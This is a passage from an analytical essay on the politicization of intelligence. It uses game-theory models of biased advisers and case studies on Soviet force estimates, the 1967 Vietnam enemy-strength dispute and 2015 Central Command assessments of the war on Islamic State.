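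In this version of the earlier example, the adviser who wants to end aid to a foreign government has to decide how much to give. The dollar figures are invented. The government needs between $1 billion and $2 billion to survive, every amount in that range is equally likely, and only the analyst knows the true one. He wants aid to match the need, and he knows that she wants to give $150 million less. Each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the aid given and the amount they prefer.

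If the policymaker believed every figure the analyst gave her, he would add $150 million to the truth and get the aid he wanted. She could subtract $150 million, just as a reader can correct for an analyst who always adds ten points to a probability. But this analyst would respond by adding $300 million, she would subtract more, and soon she could not rely on any exact figure he gave.

He can still send a rough message that she has reason to believe, by telling her only whether the need is below or above $1.2 billion. If he says "below", she estimates the need at $1.1 billion, the middle of that range, and gives $950 million. If he says "above", she estimates it at $1.6 billion and gives $1.45 billion. When the true need is exactly $1.2 billion, both grants are $250 million away from the amount he prefers, so he doesn't care which she gives. He prefers the smaller grant when the need is lower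 and the larger one when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

Crawford and Sobel's model gives the cost of this vagueness. If the whole range of possible needs counts as 1, the analyst's bias, written b, is 0.15. He can send n distinct messages only if b is smaller than 1/(2n(n − 1)). Two messages are thus possible when b is below 1/4, but three only when it is below 1/12. With n messages, the policymaker's mean squared error is

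1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3.

With two messages and a bias of 0.15, the policymaker's average squared error is 0.043, compared with 0.083 if she and the analyst do not communicate. Her typical error falls from about $289 million to $208 million. The analyst knows the exact figure, but the message removes only about half of her squared error.

Suppose now that she wants to give either $150 million more than the government needs or $150 million less, with equal odds, and that only she knows which. The analyst still wants aid to match the need, which is $1.5 billion. If he reports this truthfully, she will give either $1.35 billion or $1.65 billion, which is $150 million away from what he wants either way. If he claims $1.6 billion, the grant will be off by $50 million if she prefers to give less than the need, but by $250 million if she prefers to give more. Because he minds large gaps disproportionately,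 this or any other false figure would leave him worse off on average. He can therefore report the exact need and she can believe him, which reduces her error about the need to zero.

Jain and Roy prove the general point for a company whose headquarters takes advice from a regional manager. The manager's advice depends on the conflict of interest she expects, even if headquarters knows more about the actual conflict. In the aid example, the expected conflict is zero because the two possible conflicts cancel out. The policymaker loses nothing, since she still knows her own preference when she decides.

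Full disclosure is possible in this case but not certain. The model also allows an outcome in which the analyst says nothing useful because he expects the policymaker to ignore him, and she ignores him because he says nothing useful. Full disclosure also depends on the analyst disliking too much aid as strongly as too little. An analyst who feared a collapse far more than waste would inflate the figure even if he didn't know what she wanted.

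### When hiding the conflict does not help

The possible conflicts must also point in opposite directions. Suppose the analyst knows that the policymaker never wants to give more than the government needs. She wants to give either exactly that amount or $300 million less, with equal odds. The expected conflict is again $150 million, so if she hides her preference, he can send only the two rough messages, and her mean squared error is 0.043. If she reveals it, he will tell her everything when they agree and nothing useful when they don't, which gives a slightly lower average error of 0.042. But if the two possibilities are $50 million and $250 million less, secrecy is better, with an error of 0.043 against 0.050 for openness. So in this theory, neither secrecy nor openness is always better once the analyst knows the direction of the conflict.

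In Jain and Roy's main example, too, the conflict always runs in the same direction. On the paper's normalized scale, headquarters' loss falls from 0.0257 when it reveals nothing to 0.0242 when it reveals everything that bears on the conflict, and to 0.0227 when it issues a deliberately imprecise report. These figures include the effect on headquarters' own forecast of demand, which in that example depends on the same report. A policymaker who already knows what she wants does not face that extra loss, but she still cannot hide the average conflict.

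The Sihanoukville economists would have been hard to shield because they could see, without knowing the White House's exact plans, that proof of arms shipments would help people who wanted to extend the war into Cambodia. Keeping the plans from them could have made them less certain, but a wider war would still have seemed a more likely result of their finding than a narrower one.

Checking reports later does not directly deter an analyst who cares only about policy, because he gets what he wants when the policymaker acts. It doesn't matter to him if she discovers the slant a year later. Checking deters an analyst only if he also cares about his reputation or his job.

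A mediator who collects the analyst's information and recommends an action may not help much either. At a known bias of 0.15, the best mediator would reduce the policymaker's loss only from 0.0433 to 0.0425, according to the formulas that Jain and Roy use. She would gain far more if she could commit in advance to giving whatever amount the analyst named, up to $1.7 billion. Her loss would then fall to 0.018, because the ceiling would limit how much he could exaggerate. Policymakers can rarely make such a commitment about foreign policy, and one who did would hand much of the decision to the analyst, which Kent's division of labor was meant to prevent.

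### When the analyst needs the hidden fact

Latham's presidents hold beliefs that are unrelated to the true level of the threat, and Jain and Roy assume that the fact behind the conflict is unrelated to what the expert is judging. Jain and Roy leave cases where the two are strongly related to later work. Intelligence questions are often such cases, because what the United States plans to do can change what will happen abroad.

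Hiding a policymaker's opinion from an analyst need not do much harm. If she has her own reasons to expect a government to fall, she can combine them with the analyst's independent reading once she has it. She may even judge better, because a report that already reflected her opinion would lead her to count the same reasons twice. Hiding a fact that changes the meaning of the evidence can do more harm. If the analyst wrongly assumes that aid will continue, a policymaker who plans to end it cannot correct his figure herself, because she doesn't know the country well enough.

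Not knowing the decision is also different from knowing less about the world. Jain and Roy describe separate work, including Fischer and Stocken (2001) and Ivanov (2010), in which a biased expert with less exact information about his subject can communicate better, though he then has less to communicate.

The models therefore support preference shielding more strongly than decision shielding. Hiding the policymaker's preferred answer can remove a reason to slant a report while leaving the analyst everything he needs to judge the question. Hiding the decision may also leave an analyst who wants to influence it unsure which way to slant his report, but it can make the work of an analyst who had no wish to slant anything worse. It is hard to hide the preference without hiding the decision, however, because an analyst who knows that a policymaker is considering ending aid can often guess what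 she would like to hear.

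## The case for telling analysts about the decision

Willmoore Kendall thought analysts could not help policymakers if they studied foreign countries but ignored what the United States might do about them. He taught political science at Yale while Kent taught history there. In 1946 and 1947 he had run research on Latin America, first in the State Department's intelligence office and then in the organization that became the CIA. Kent wanted analysts and policymakers to belong to separate organizations that stayed in regular contact. In his 1949 review of Kent's book, which Davis quotes at length, Kendall agreed that analysts needed guidance from policymakers but disagreed with Kent about what the analyst's job was.

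### Predictions that depend on what policymakers do

Kendall complained that American intelligence had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction" that went back to Pearl Harbor. He wrote that intelligence officers were ashamed that they had not told Secretary of State George Marshall the day and hour a revolution would break out in Colombia. They treated the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and thought their job was to tell planners what was on it. But the planners were trying to influence events, so they needed to know what they could change.

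Kendall's example was General Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of office in France. An absolute prediction would be that de Gaulle will come to power in six months. To make a contingent prediction, an analyst names the factors that will determine whether and when he comes to power, and explains how outsiders could influence each one. An American analyst doing this needs some idea of what the United States might do. Kendall objected that Kent's analysts had to stop their research at the "3-mile limit", the edge of American waters, even when a question led them across it. As a result, their reports covered only the American policy in force, because the alternatives counted as domestic matters.

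An absolute prediction can also turn out false because policymakers acted on it. If analysts warn of a coup and the United States helps to prevent it, their forecast looks like a mistake. A forecast that a coup will happen unless the army gets paid doesn't have this problem. Kendall's own example has a different weakness because it lists factors without giving odds. Almost any outcome would be consistent with it, so policymakers would find it hard to tell a good analyst from a bad one. Analysts can fix this by giving the probability of an outcome under each course of action.

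Davis doubts that Kendall had many allies in 1949. He thinks some contemporaries, probably including Kent, considered it irresponsible of Kendall to mix intelligence and policy. Kent and Kendall were closer on contingent forecasts than this suggests, because Kent let analysts compare courses of action if policymakers asked them to. Kendall did not expect policymakers to ask, or to give any other guidance, unless analysts offered them more than Kent allowed.

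### How an average can mislead

A made-up example about sanctions shows what an analyst loses by not knowing the policymaker's options. A policymaker wants a foreign government to stop arming rebels in a neighboring country, and she asks an analyst how likely sanctions are to make it stop. She is considering either freezing its leaders' foreign bank accounts or embargoing its oil. The freeze has a 10 percent chance of working, and the embargo 70 percent. Without sanctions, the government will not stop.

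The analyst knows the country well enough to give both figures, but nobody has told him which sanctions are under discussion. He thinks a freeze and an embargo are equally likely, so he reports the average, 40 percent. The policymaker values success at 100 points. She subtracts 20 points for the lost trade and diplomatic trouble a freeze would cause, and 50 for an embargo.

| | Asset freeze | Oil embargo |
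|---|---|---|
| Cost | 20 | 50 |
| True chance of success | 10% | 70% |
| Expected gain after cost | −10 | +20 |
| Chance of success in the averaged forecast | 40% | 40% |
| Apparent gain after cost | +20 | −10 |

Although the analyst's report is honest, it will mislead her about both options if she applies the 40 percent to each. She will choose the freeze, which is worse than doing nothing, and reject the embargo, which is worth imposing.

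She will probably guess that an embargo would work better than a freeze, but the decision depends on how much better. She could not work that out from knowing how the analyst reached his figure. An average of 40 percent could also come from a 30 percent chance for the freeze and a 50 percent chance for the embargo, and in that case the freeze would be the better choice.

The average also mixes the analyst's judgment of the foreign government with his guesses about Washington. If he hears rumors and decides that an embargo is three times as likely as a freeze, his forecast rises from 40 to 55 percent. A reader could easily take the rise to mean that the foreign government had weakened.

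Checking forecasts against results may not expose the problem. If policymakers in many similar cases chose freezes half the time and embargoes the other half, sanctions would work 40 percent of the time, as the analyst predicted. Anyone who checked only whether events he called 40 percent likely happened that often would think his record was excellent.

The analyst could do better by giving separate figures for a freeze and an embargo, even if no one has told him the options. This works when there are only a few obvious possibilities. But real sanctions vary in whether they cover banks, include oil, exempt food, have allied support, or come with an offer to lift them later. Those five choices alone make 32 possible packages, too many to study carefully, so he needs to know which few the policymaker is considering.

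### Gates and Davis

Robert Gates revived much of Kendall's argument when he ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986. Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s, remarked that CIA analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted every assessment to explain what its main judgments meant for American policy and, preferably, to point out an opportunity or threat facing its readers. He said analysts could do this only if they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and understood American objectives.

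Gates's manner did not help his case. Three days after taking over, he told the analysts their recent work had been "flabby" and "complacent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates’ Fiery Rebuttal Shows His Darker Side*. When President George H. W. Bush nominated him to head the CIA in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting intelligence on the Soviet Union. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* describes testimony from two former analysts that he had blocked reports challenging the administration's hard line. His defenders pointed to estimates from the same years that displeased the administration.

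These accusations concern pressure on what analysts concluded, not what they knew about American decisions. A manager could tell analysts about every option without pressing them toward a conclusion. But Gates asked for relevance and, his critics believed, also made clear which conclusions he wanted. An analyst working for such a manager may reasonably take a request to be more useful to policymakers as a request to agree with them.

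After winning confirmation, Gates addressed the charges in a March 1992 speech to CIA staff, *Guarding Against Politicization* (Gates, 1992). He said that even the perception that someone had tainted the search for truth should trouble the agency. *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015) summarizes his remedies. Managers should challenge assessments but welcome dissent, and analysts should challenge their managers. Gates also wanted fewer layers of review and less simplification for the sake of consensus. None of these remedies would move analysts further from policymakers.

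He also told analysts that some of their complaints were mistaken. Pherson and Pherson's *How Do I Deal With Politicization?* quotes his instruction to "discard the academic mindset that says their work is their own". He had a point, since a manager who corrects a weak argument has not politicized it. But a manager who wants a different conclusion can claim to be doing the same thing.

Davis turned these ideas into working methods. He taught CIA workshops on "opportunity analysis" and belonged to a group at the National Strategy Information Center, a research organization that promoted the approach. As Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, explains, opportunity analysis covers four subjects:

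- ways to advance American interests, from diplomacy to covert action
- weaknesses of foreign leaders, parties and movements
- factors that the United States can influence
- the likely results abroad of particular American actions

An analyst can study a foreign leader's weaknesses without knowing Washington's plans, but forecasting the results of an American action requires knowing, or guessing, what the action is.

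Douglas MacEachin, who ran CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout. The scout studies the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan the game, then watches from the stands and reports what the coach can exploit. He doesn't predict the final score. The comparison explains why a forecast alone is of limited use, but it makes the analyst's position look easier than it is, because a coach soon finds out whether the scout was right.

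Policymakers may want help with an option that will probably fail. Davis notes in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* that when analysts call something unlikely, they usually mean the odds are about three to one against it, and they are ready to move on. A policymaker may think a one-in-four chance is worth pursuing, especially if American pressure or incentives could improve it. In Davis's "action analysis," analysts identify plausible initiatives and weigh their costs and benefits, while policymakers choose among them and take responsibility. If a president insists on trying something against the odds, Davis thinks analysts should state those odds plainly and suggest how to improve them.

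This can turn into telling policymakers what they like to hear. Pherson and Pherson report that one of them, as national intelligence officer for Latin America, tried to match his warnings with an equal number of insights that policymakers could use. The practice probably made policymakers more willing to listen to him, but when threats outnumber opportunities, an analyst who follows this rule may include weak opportunities or leave out real warnings.

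### Are distant analysts ignored?

Davis reports in *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling* that former policymakers readily admitted to leaving some CIA products unread because they expected to lose nothing by it. One had been spending more than 60 hours a week on a negotiation when the CIA sent him an article about that week's events. He felt insulted, said "I am the story", and asked for something he didn't already know. These accounts are believable, but they come from interviews and meetings and don't show how often policymakers ignored analysts or whether their decisions suffered.

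Several expert groups reached similar conclusions in 1996. A Twentieth Century Fund task force found that military readers made good use of intelligence analysis, but civilian policymakers too often considered it unreliable, unhelpful or irrelevant. A Council on Foreign Relations task force concluded that irrelevance was arguably a bigger problem than politicization. The Brown Commission, which Congress had set up, found that senior officials with their own briefers or liaison officers were generally satisfied, while many others felt poorly served.

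Both findings about satisfied readers are consistent with the case for keeping analysts close to policymakers, since the Defense Department has its own intelligence agency and a personal briefer learns what a policymaker needs. But Defense Department readers may be satisfied because military questions are easier to answer usefully than political ones, and senior officials may be satisfied because they get better service of every kind.

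The groups were also less independent of one another than they seem. Richard Kerr, a former head of CIA analysis, and Morton Abramowitz, a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, sat on both task forces. Davis testified to the Brown Commission that an analyst in no danger of being politicized was probably not doing his job, and the commission quoted him and agreed. He then counted the commission's findings among the evidence in his own review.

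Distance may not have been the main reason that policymakers ignored analysts. *Intelligence and Policymaking* (Gomez, 2023) reports that by 1994, 60 intelligence officers and policymakers at a CIA-sponsored seminar were already calling closer relations "the new orthodoxy". The 1996 groups still found widespread dissatisfaction. The changes may not have gone far enough, but policymakers were also short of time and could get information from journalists, think tanks and their own staffs. Seating analysts closer to them would not have changed that.

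Miller (2018), who worked for 25 years in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, argues in *Intelligence and Policy* for as little separation as possible between analysts and policymakers. The bureau's analysts work alongside the department's policymakers and attend many of their meetings. Yet when Richard Holbrooke took charge of European policy in 1994, he told Miller that he wanted only the intelligence he needed, when he needed it, rather than streams of it. Even analysts who worked in the same building could still have trouble getting a busy policymaker's attention.

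Gomez, a former intelligence officer, goes further and proposes permanently assigning analysts to policy offices. They would sit beside policymakers and join their meetings, but their home agencies would still evaluate their work and manage their careers. He cites official reviews going back to 1949 that called for closer contact. Their agreement is some evidence in his favor, but he gives none that compares the decisions of offices with embedded analysts to those of similar offices without them.

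He also cites a 2023 survey that weakens the claim that policymakers ignore analysts. More than 73 percent of the policymakers who responded said they used intelligence every day, and their satisfaction was exceptionally high, even though most analysts still worked in separate agencies. But they said intelligence had less influence on their daily decisions, and wanted quicker access to it. Policymakers who choose to answer a survey about intelligence may also like it more than those who don't.

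The evidence that distant analysts are ignored is therefore at most suggestive. The sanctions example gives a stronger reason to tell analysts about the decision, because the averaged forecast misleads a policymaker who reads it carefully.

### Giving analysts the options without the favorite

People who favor separation can accept the lesson of the sanctions example and still object to closeness. The analyst needs to know that the policymaker is considering a freeze and an embargo, but not which one she prefers. She could end the decision shielding and keep the preference shielding by sending him both options and asking how likely each is to work. He would answer 10 percent and 70 percent.

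The former intelligence officer for Latin America in Pherson and Pherson's book answered policymakers in much this way. When they asked what they should do, he set out three or four options with the pros and cons of each, stated how much confidence the agencies had in the reporting behind the options, and left the choice to them. He also sent each paper to other departments with a stake in the issue. An analyst who would be embarrassed to show the State Department what he wrote for the Defense Department has probably slanted it. These habits make it harder for an analyst to serve one policymaker's preference unnoticed, even though they don't hide that preference from him.

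Hiding the preference is harder, because a list of options can give it away. If the choices are to do nothing, impose an embargo or invade, most analysts will guess that whoever wrote the list wants the embargo. They will also notice if the embargo comes with dates, exemptions and a list of allies while the other options get one line each.

The wording of a request can be just as revealing. Pherson and Pherson contrast asking where Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were, which assumes that they existed, with asking about the status of Iraq's weapons programs. Sometimes a policymaker or manager asks for only one side. Pillar recalls in The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence* that Gates ordered a paper assembling the evidence that the Soviet Union was behind the 1981 shooting of Pope John Paul II, and never asked for one making the opposite case. The analysts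 who wrote the paper could tell from the request which answer Gates favored.

Even neutral questions reveal a policymaker's preference as they accumulate. Suppose the analyst at first thinks the policymaker is equally likely to favor the freeze or the embargo, and knows that officials usually ask two-thirds of their follow-up questions about the option they favor. After one question about the embargo, he should be 67 percent sure that she favors it. That rises to 80 percent after two in a row and 89 percent after three. In the earlier example, a director who wanted to seem able would slant his report at 80 percent certainty unless the truth came out fairly often.

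A go-between could prevent some of this by asking the same questions about every option, shuffling their order and adding a few options that nobody favors. But analysts would waste time on the added options, and the go-between would have to keep the preference secret from the analysts. *In the CIA* (Ford 1991) describes how word can pass down the chain that some judgments are unwelcome. The arrangement would also stop policymakers from questioning analysts freely, since free questioning reveals a preference. Davis found that many policymakers prefer oral briefings because they can cross-examine the analyst.

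Davis wanted analysts to study policymakers' statements and agendas, not to be shielded from their preferences. He thought policymakers were entitled to change the question or ask for another look at the evidence. He relied on rigorous methods to keep analysts honest, and argued that policymakers themselves want the truth because bad information leads to failed policies. That argument is less reassuring when a policy takes years to fail, or when a policymaker mainly needs an argument to win over Congress.

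A simpler safeguard would be for the analyst to receive the list in writing and record a probability for each option before talking to the policymaker. The policymaker could then question the analyst freely, and the analyst would have to explain any change to his figures. This would protect the first figures from hints in the conversation, though not from a preference the policymaker had already announced in public.

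As with the earlier warning about ending aid, nobody can check a contingent forecast for an option that policymakers don't try. This matters if the analyst has his own policy preference. An analyst who fears that an embargo will lead to war could put its chance of success at 30 percent instead of 70. The policymaker would then drop the embargo as not worth trying, and no later event would show that the analyst's figure was wrong.

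## Do estimates shift toward what leaders believe?

If analysts pander, they should exaggerate an enemy's strength to presidents who fear that enemy and understate it to presidents who are less worried. Latham tested this prediction of his model on American estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. These estimates suit the test unusually well because they contain numbers, and researchers later worked out roughly what those numbers should have been.

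### Soviet bombers and missiles

Latham collected declassified Top Secret reports from 1956 to 1988 on three kinds of Soviet weapon that could reach the United States: long-range bombers, land-based intercontinental missiles and submarine-launched missiles. Each report estimated how many of these weapons the Soviets had and forecast how many they would have in later years. He calculated the error in each figure by subtracting the count that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Natural Resources Defense Council compiled after the Cold War, so a positive error means that analysts overestimated. Because most reports made several forecasts for several weapons, he had 317 errors across seven presidents, from Eisenhower to Reagan.

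Some reports gave different forecasts for different outcomes of arms-control talks. Latham used the forecast that matched what the negotiators agreed, so as not to fault analysts for a treaty they couldn't foresee. He also left out forecasts for years after 1990, because the reports had not allowed for the Soviet collapse.

He had no direct measure of how dangerous each president thought the Soviet Union was, so he used two substitutes. One was DW-NOMINATE, which scores politicians from liberal to conservative by the positions they take on votes in Congress. It is a rough guide to hawkishness. Nixon, for example, scores as very conservative, but he opened relations with communist China and signed an arms-limitation agreement with Moscow.

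For the other measure, Latham compared the words in each president's defense speeches with those that the most liberal and most conservative tenths of congressmen used in defense debates. A president who favored the conservatives' words scores high. Latham used only speeches from before the president received detailed secret briefings, so the estimates could not have influenced the score. For Nixon, Latham used speeches from the 1960 campaign, eight years before Nixon won the presidency.

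The equation he estimated has this form:

error = a + b × (president's score) + c × (years ahead) + adjustments for weapon type, better satellites and the passage of time

If analysts pander, b should be positive. It was 122.8 on the voting scale, with a standard error of 43.9, and 128.4 on the speech scale, with a standard error of 41.5. (The standard error indicates how far chance might have moved the result.) So when a president was one unit more hawkish, the estimates he received were about 125 weapons higher for each kind of weapon, relative to the actual number. One unit is a large difference, about two standard deviations, and one standard deviation corresponds to about 60 weapons. That is a small error for land-based missiles, of which the Soviets had well over a thousand by the 1970s, but a large one for long-range bombers, of which they never had more than a few hundred.

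The effect was larger in forecasts than in estimates of current forces. On the voting scale, one unit added about 42 weapons to a current estimate and 164 to a forecast. On the speech scale, one unit added 68 and 165, though the 68 could easily be chance. Latham's model can explain this, since analysts run less risk of exposure when nobody can check a number for years. But the difference is only weakly significant, and every kind of mistake can grow larger in a long forecast. An analyst who sincerely overestimates how fast the Soviets are building missiles will be further off after five years than after one.

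The effect was too small to distinguish from zero in a president's first year and larger in later years. Latham suggests that analysts may need time to learn what a new president believes. However, first-year reports also draw on work from the previous administration, and agencies may avoid sudden changes that would look like pandering.

### What seven presidents can establish

Latham is in effect comparing seven presidencies, because the 317 errors are not independent. Every forecast made under Carter, for example, gets Carter's score, and most of those forecasts relied on the same satellites, methods and senior analysts. If those analysts misjudged the capacity of Soviet shipyards, they would have repeated the mistake in many forecasts.

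Latham recognizes this and calculated his standard errors to allow for it. The resulting 95 percent range for the voting-scale result is about 15 to 230 weapons. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the usual method tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few groups, and he could not apply the standard corrections.

| Weapons added per unit of hawkishness (standard error) | Voting scale | Speech scale |
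|---|---|---|
| Main result | 122.8 (43.9) | 128.4 (41.5) |
| Reports before Carter's presidency only | 151.2 (58.9) | 156.4 (46.0) |
| Separate baseline for each CIA director | 129.4 (29.7) | 119.5 (28.8) |
| Adjusted for superpower tension | 83.0 (32.2) | 89.5 (27.8) |
| One average error per president | 60.8 (38.5) | 70.6 (43.9) |

The last row gives the most reason for caution. When Latham used a single average error for each presidency, the effect kept its direction but shrank to about half its size. If hawkishness made no difference, chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about one time in six.

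With so few presidents, a single one can also change the result. Eisenhower received the largest overestimates on average, including forecasts of a fast-growing missile force before the Soviets had deployed any intercontinental missiles, but the speech scale rates him as more dovish than everyone except Johnson and Carter. Latham also measured errors as percentages of the true count, which gives more weight to Eisenhower's years because the Soviet arsenal was small then. With errors measured this way, the speech measure no longer had a significant effect, and after adjustment for superpower tension the estimated effect was slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

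Leaving Eisenhower out restored the expected result, with an effect of seven to ten percentage points per standard deviation. Latham justifies leaving him out because fear of the Soviet Union was at its height and American spy technology was at an early stage. But under his theory, analysts are freest to pander when nobody can check their work, so Eisenhower's presidency should be one of the better places to find pandering toward a president's views.

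### What else could explain the pattern

Voters may prefer hawkish presidents when the Soviet Union looks threatening, and the same sense of threat may lead analysts to assume the worst. To test this, Latham controlled for the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin* sets closer to midnight when it considers nuclear war more likely. The effect of ideology fell by nearly a third, to 83.3 on the voting scale and 90.0 on the speech scale in Latham's slides of October 2012. The paper's figures, shown in the table, differ slightly. Both results remained statistically significant. But the clock is a crude measure of tension, and some of the remaining effect may reflect tension it missed.

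The effect is unlikely to come from hawkish presidents appointing hawkish intelligence chiefs. Latham finds that it persists among reports from before 1977, when presidents did not usually replace the CIA director on taking office. It also persists when he gives each director a separate baseline. These results can't rule out changes among less senior staff as an explanation.

Latham thinks it unlikely that presidents ordered the slant, because only the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council saw these reports, so the reports could not be used to persuade the public. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) weakens that argument. It concludes that both the Nixon and Ford administrations politicized intelligence on Soviet strategic forces. If Rovner is right, analysts came under pressure from above on the subject Latham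 studied during two of the seven presidencies he covered.

Analysts may also have been correcting earlier mistakes. They overestimated Soviet missiles under Eisenhower, underestimated them under Johnson, and overestimated them again after Nixon's first years in office. After an embarrassing error, analysts might well have shifted their estimates in the opposite direction, whoever was president. Latham adjusts for the previous year's Soviet arsenal, but not for whether the previous estimates had been too high or too low.

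Latham circulated the study in 2012 as a job-market paper, which economists write to apply for academic posts. It appears never to have been published in a journal, and there seems to be no published replication or rebuttal. The pattern is therefore suggestive, but much less secure than one would expect from 317 observations.

If analysts did pander, neither separating them from policy departments nor shielding them from leaders' preferences would easily prevent it. The CIA, which presented these reports to the president, was already outside the departments that made defense policy. And Latham inferred the presidents' views from speeches that any analyst could have read.

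### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

Statistics on errors can't show whether analysts knew which number their superiors wanted. In the 1967 dispute over the size of communist forces in South Vietnam, officials wrote down much of what they knew about this. Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, reconstructed the dispute from the agency's files in an official history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998).

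American strategy was to kill or capture enemy fighters faster than the communists could replace them, so success was measured partly by the size of the enemy force. The military command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, kept the official count. In the summer of 1967 the command was telling reporters that the total was about 299,000. CIA analysts working from captured documents thought the true figure was closer to 500,000, and Sam Adams, the analyst whose memo his superiors had shelved, believed it might be 600,000. The main dispute was between the CIA and Westmoreland's command, although Latham attributes the low figures to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

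Part of the disagreement was about whom to count, and an honest analyst could have taken either side. The communists had part-time village militias as well as full-time soldiers, supply troops, guerrillas and political organizers. The command argued that the militias consisted largely of old people, women and teenagers with few weapons, and that counting them as soldiers would mislead readers. The CIA replied that the militias laid mines and booby traps, which caused many American casualties.

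The command also wanted to leave the militias out because of how the press would react. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington to ask that the new estimate omit them. He warned that including them would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, and that reporters would compare this with the 299,000 figure and reach a gloomy conclusion, whatever explanation officials gave. He pointed out that the command had been projecting "an image of success".

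In September George Carver, who handled Vietnam for CIA director Richard Helms, flew to Saigon to negotiate. He cabled Helms that Westmoreland seemed to have effectively ordered that the total stay below 300,000. Officers in the command also understood the limit. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who had defended the command's figures in talks with the CIA, later testified that he had thought them too low.

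Carver and Westmoreland agreed within days of that cable that the estimate would give numbers for soldiers, supply troops and guerrillas, list the political organizers separately, and describe the militias without a number. Helms approved it, and the version issued in November put enemy military strength at 223,000 to 248,000. A reader who compared that with the old total of 299,000 could easily mistake a change in categories for a fall in enemy strength.

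Organizational separation helped for a while. Westmoreland had no power over CIA analysts' careers, so they could argue for a higher number for most of the year. But the agencies had to agree on a joint estimate, and Helms and Carver gave way even though Westmoreland had no authority over them either. Preference shielding could hardly have worked, because the command had already given its number to the newspapers and any analyst could see that a much higher one would be unwelcome.

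Rovner attributes this kind of pressure to domestic politics. Leaders who have committed to a controversial policy want intelligence agencies to support it publicly, because people assume the agencies have secret information. By his account, the Johnson administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it. The timing of the dispute fits this explanation, because in 1967 the administration was trying to persuade a doubtful public that it was winning the war.

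None of this proves that the CIA's higher figure was correct. Westmoreland denied suppressing anything. He sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused his command of hiding the enemy's true strength, but dropped the case in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict.

Carver briefed President Johnson on the higher figures in March 1968, after the communists' Tet Offensive had discredited much of the earlier optimism. Latham puts the briefing "by 1969", which appears to be a mistake, because he also writes that Johnson announced four days later that he would not run again. Johnson made that announcement on March 31, 1968.

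### The war on Islamic State

Analysts at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, made a similar complaint in 2015. The command had begun bombing Islamic State in Iraq in August 2014, and the United States was helping to train the Iraqi army. The command's intelligence staff had to assess the Iraqi forces as well as the enemy, a requirement that the Pentagon's acting inspector general later called atypical. A poor assessment of the Iraqi army therefore reflected badly on the command's own work, and analysts could tell which answer it would prefer without being told.

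The analysts had little organizational separation to protect them. Some belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency, but they worked at the command, whose intelligence chiefs edited their assessments. On May 28, 2015, one analyst filed a formal complaint alleging that senior intelligence officials were making the war look more successful than it was. According to the complaint, the officials made many changes, some small, that added up to a false account. A second analyst made similar accusations.

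The House Joint Task Force (2016), which three Republican committee chairmen set up, reported that 40 percent of analysts responding to a survey had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The survey ran from August to October 2015, according to The Hill's *GOP* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016) attributed the figure to analysts "interviewed", which cannot be right because the task force formally interviewed only five of the command's analysts.

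The Intercept cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which reports that over 65 percent of respondents to a 2015 survey of the command thought their analysis had suffered because of politicization, editorial disagreement or a mismatch with earlier assessments. An editor may have good reasons to disagree with an analyst, so the 40 percent figure is a better guide to suspected distortion, though it counts what analysts believed had happened, not proven cases.

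The task force concluded that the command's assessments were consistently more optimistic than the judgments of its own senior analysts. In the cases it studied, the assessments were also significantly more optimistic than other agencies' work, and usually more optimistic than events justified. Senior officials had repeatedly used informal reports from coalition forces in the field to change drafts, and the changes appeared to go only in the optimistic direction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Intelligence Questions* notes that the task force did not assert that the White House had asked for this.

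The inquiry's three members were all Republicans investigating a Democratic administration's war. Four other analysts declined to speak to them, Defense Department officials sat in on the interviews, and the department supplied only some of the assessments they requested. But Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, agreed that the command had not made enough room for dissent.

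The Pentagon's inspector general conducted a much larger investigation and reached a different conclusion. Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general, described it to Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2017). His office interviewed 120 witnesses and searched more than 17 million files. It did not substantiate the charge that anyone had falsified intelligence, and it found no systematic or intentional distortion by the command's leaders.

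His staff also tested the complaint statistically. They drew a random sample of 140 finished assessments and checked whether each edit between the first and final versions made Islamic State or the Iraqi forces look stronger or weaker. Over the whole period, from May 2014 to September 2015, they found no statistically significant tilt. But from October 2014 to January 2015, more edits made Islamic State look weaker than stronger.

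This is a good test of whether editors slanted drafts, but it can't detect a slant already in the first draft. Suppose an analyst learns that his bosses demand extra evidence for bad news, and starts leaving out any he can't document thoroughly. The editors then have less to change, and their edits look balanced. RAND's study, based on interviews with nearly a dozen current and former officials, found that intelligence agencies tend to introduce bias through this kind of self-censorship. Nobody has shown how much self-censorship occurred at Central Command.

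The investigators also applied different standards. The task force asked mainly whether assessments were too optimistic, while the inspector general looked for intent or a systematic pattern. An assessment can be too optimistic without anyone intending it, particularly if Pillar is right that analysts make many adjustments unconsciously. Among Fine's witnesses, some outside officials thought the command's assessments matched their own and others found them somewhat more optimistic, but none considered them unreasonable.

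Almost half of the analysts who gave Fine's office an opinion believed intelligence was being skewed in some way. Some described the higher burden of proof for bad news. Fine thought poor communication had fed their suspicions. For example, the command's leaders cut a daily summary from more than ten pages to two or three, a decision he considered reasonable but badly explained. But even a mistaken belief about what leaders want could lead an analyst to soften a draft.

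### Forensic experts assigned to a side

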